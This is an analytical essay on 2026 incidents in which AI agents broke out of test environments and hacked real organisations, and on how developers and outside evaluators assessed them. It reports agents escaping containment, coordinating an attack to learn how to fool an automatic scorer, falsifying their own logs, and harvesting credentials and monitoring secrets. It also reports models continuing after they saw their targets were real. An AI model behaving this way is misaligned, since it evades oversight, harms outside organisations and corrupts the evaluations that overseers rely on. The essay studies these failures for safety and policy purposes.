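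Late discovery also makes an absence of reported break-ins less informative. Suppose a pessimist gives a 50% chance that some agent will break into an outside system in the next three months, and an optimist gives 5%. If people notice every break-in before the quarter ends, a quarter with no reports favours the optimist by 1.9 to 1. If they notice only one in ten by then, it favours the optimist by about 1.05 to 1. A reported break-in would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1 in both cases. On 1 July 2026, nearly everyone was unaware of any break-ins, although agents had already broken into at least two organisations.

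After July, developers searched much harder for incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company's review of tests goes back to November 2025. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from leading companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or falsified their results. These totals don't show that agents were getting worse, because a longer search finds more incidents even if the rate is constant.

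A better way to measure a trend is to apply the same test throughout a period. OpenAI did this for a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Its monitors found that cheating attempts and unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. The agents sometimes received rewards after cheating, which would have encouraged more of it.

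### What changed in the written assessments

On 24 July, the day it identified its three incidents, Anthropic published a safety assessment of its new model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated the model's overall alignment risk, the risk from harmful actions that its developer did not intend, as "very low". Anthropic relied heavily on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had also rated very low. It considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new worrying tendencies in the newer model.

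But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the two configurations of the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 was involved in one of the incidents. The rating could still be right, because a model can break into a company during a test and be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, the incident shows the weakness of inheriting a rating, since whatever the assessors missed about the old model carries over to the new one.

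Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 had tried to get round restrictions, or to gain access it shouldn't have, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored during internal use. Rates this low can still include serious incidents. Only six of the 141,006 test runs, about 0.004%, involved break-ins, but those six reached three real organisations. The two figures measure different things, attempts in everyday use and actual break-ins during hacking tests, but at a rate of 0.01%, a million responses could include up to 100 attempts.

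By September Anthropic's overall rating had moved from "very low" to "low". The incidents are an obvious explanation, but there could be others. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened security and reorganised its staff. These changes should have lowered the risk if they worked, while a more capable model could have raised it. Anthropic could separate these causes by rating the July model again with what it knew in September. If that model's rating also rose, the cause would be new evidence or a new method rather than a new model.

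The size of the change is also unclear. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the odds rose about tenfold, but if the terms meant 0.5% and 0.6%, the odds hardly changed. The same two terms had caused confusion in June, when Anthropic corrected the summary of its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section.

OpenAI's response also had more than one cause. It isolated the model mainly responsible for the attack, delayed some of its largest training runs and set stricter requirements for later models. It said that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the incident and, separately, because of the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, whose release it had delayed. Its researchers also used what they had learned about the attack to improve their monitors, then ran them over old records. They found misbehaviour from months earlier, so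 part of what OpenAI learned came from better detection of a risk that already existed.

According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR assessed agents at four companies in early 2026 and warned that they could secretly start small unauthorised operations and exploit gaps in monitoring, though they could not hold up under thorough investigation. The operation in July was much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

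The early METR assessment covered older models, which partly explains this difference in scale. The incidents also do not directly contradict METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR based that judgement partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, whereas the July agents ran in tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. It could test this claim by repeating the runs in a properly sealed environment with those safeguards on.

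### Where outsiders disagreed with developers

OpenAI and the outside investigators published accounts of the Hugging Face attack on the same day but emphasised different motives. OpenAI wrote that a primary driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also described agents reasoning about the scorer, so the two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Developers can stop agents from finding answers by hiding the answers better, but agents that study how to fool a scorer threaten the tests on which risk assessments depend.

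The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. But human evaluators may read the same records, so falsifying them could mislead people too.

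Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task, which was not true of these agents. During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. A Hugging Face employee also told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that still looks right.

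Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left them connected, so it was fairly reasonable for them to treat a real company as part of the exercise. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the systems it was attacking were real, and it did not stop. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from poor evidence that it was in a simulation. The operational mistake made the attacks possible but doesn't fully explain why these models carried on.

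A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The warning is justified because if one of three models stopped for reasons unrelated to its age, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the newest.

Outsiders also challenged the reasoning behind the ratings. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, disputed Anthropic's use of failed experiments as evidence of the model's limits. The model had wasted hours of one costly 24-hour study doing nothing, and he objected that a competent user would have stepped in. Assessors who assume users will leave a model alone will rate it as less capable than assessors who assume skilled supervision, and the summer's incidents did little to settle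 which assumption is better.

### Whether the incidents favoured pessimists

Before the incidents, few people had made predictions precise enough to score. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had argued that the risk would keep rising until it materialised and that the lack of a big disaster was only modest reassurance, but he gave no probability or date. He also quoted Anthropic's rating of the model's risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summer's events fit both his argument and Anthropic's rating. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had given numerical forecasts for some related events, but only for the whole period to 2030.

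The kind of catastrophe pessimists fear would require agents to escape control, cause extreme harm, and continue despite people's efforts to stop them. The incidents are strong evidence about escape. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will fix this.

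The evidence on harmful aims is mixed. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. But OpenAI reported that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A pessimist can point out that such resources are useful for almost any goal, including bad ones, though an optimist can reply that more than a thousand agents working together for days were still trying to do nothing worse than cheat.

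It is also unclear how well people could have stopped a determined group of agents. The Hugging Face attack had faded by 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover it. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. Agents later reached OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI then began shutting down the test runs involved. That is some evidence that people can regain control once they notice a problem, though these agents were not trying to outlast a human response.

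How much the incidents should change an optimist's mind depends on why he was optimistic. Suppose a pessimist would have given a 60% chance to incidents like these by the end of 2026. An optimist who thought developers could reliably contain agents might have given them 5%. The incidents were then 12 times as likely on the pessimist's view, and someone who had started with even odds between the two views would now give the pessimist's about a 92% chance. Another optimist might have expected agents to escape occasionally, but thought causing a catastrophe would be far too difficult for them. If he had given the incidents a 40% chance, they were only 1.5 times as likely on the pessimist's view, and someone who had started with even odds would now give that view a 60% chance.

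The companies' public responses suggest they agree more about containment than about what comes next. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards needed time to catch up. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and further alignment work could overcome this type of risk. Each company was describing its own failures, and Anthropic took care to list how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

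Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on using AI, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That caution was sensible at the time, especially because the first disclosure had prompted the search that led to the second. Later disclosures have made a pattern of escapes much harder to deny, but the harm was limited, so the same caution would still apply to anyone who counts the escapes as small catastrophes.

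### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

Wijk and colleagues' investigation is the best-documented case of outsiders examining one of these incidents. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. As a safeguard, the investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions without letting them disclose the removal.

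The larger restriction was on what the outside investigators could examine. They looked mainly at one week in July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's report suggests that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, so the investigators could not check one of its most important possible causes. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

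Other arrangements give the developer more or less control over the outsider. The table shows how they typically work, though contracts and laws can change the details.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited investigation, such as the one at OpenAI | The developer and the investigators | The investigators' own organisations | The developer, by withdrawing access |
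| Commercial testing partner | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, or the developer if access is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer and the evaluator's employer | Either of them, or a third party | Usually the developer |
| External auditor | The company or its board | The company | The company or its board |

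Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid investigator still needs the developer's permission to return. A government institute may have the same problem, even though its budget is independent. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5, and Anthropic presented the institute's results in its own assessment of the model.

A commercial partner can also contribute to the failure. Irregular supplied the environment in which all three of Anthropic's incidents began, and neither company had realised that the environment was connected to the internet. Reviewing the incidents together probably made the review faster, but each company had a reason to prefer some explanations over others. At the end of July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, including access to all the transcripts. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning an outside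 review.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months and can see problems as they arise. At OpenAI she might have heard about the unauthorised messages in May and told the people who handled the outage in July. She would be most useful if she could read transcripts without asking and report to someone outside the company, and much less useful if she could report only to the managers who had decided that the tests needn't stop. After a year among the same colleagues she might come to share their assumptions, as new employees do in Van den Steen's model.

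External auditors normally check whether a company has followed its own rules. They could have asked Anthropic for proof that its test environments were sealed without having any opinion about catastrophe. But confirming that a company followed its procedures does not show that the procedures make its models safe. For example, a developer could follow every rule for inheriting ratings from older models and pass an audit with a rating that is badly wrong.

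A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main advantage is that it breaks a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. "This test has no internet access" is such a claim, and a proper safety case would include who had verified it and how. Developers could also attach a probability to each claim. If assessors had to write down the chance that an agent would reach an outside system in the next three months, they would soon have a record that others could score. Anthropic reviewed its incidents without assigning blame, which encourages staff to admit mistakes. Scoring forecasts need not change that as long as nobody is punished for a single bad forecast.

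Incident reporting is the arrangement closest to becoming law, at least in Australia. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

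A duty to report incidents helps only once a developer has discovered them. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery, the Australian government would have known about the breach by about 15 August, almost four weeks sooner, but the breach would already have been 57 days old. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would also have to require developers to search their records regularly. In December 2026 the Australian government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027 and considering mandatory incident reporting, among other measures.
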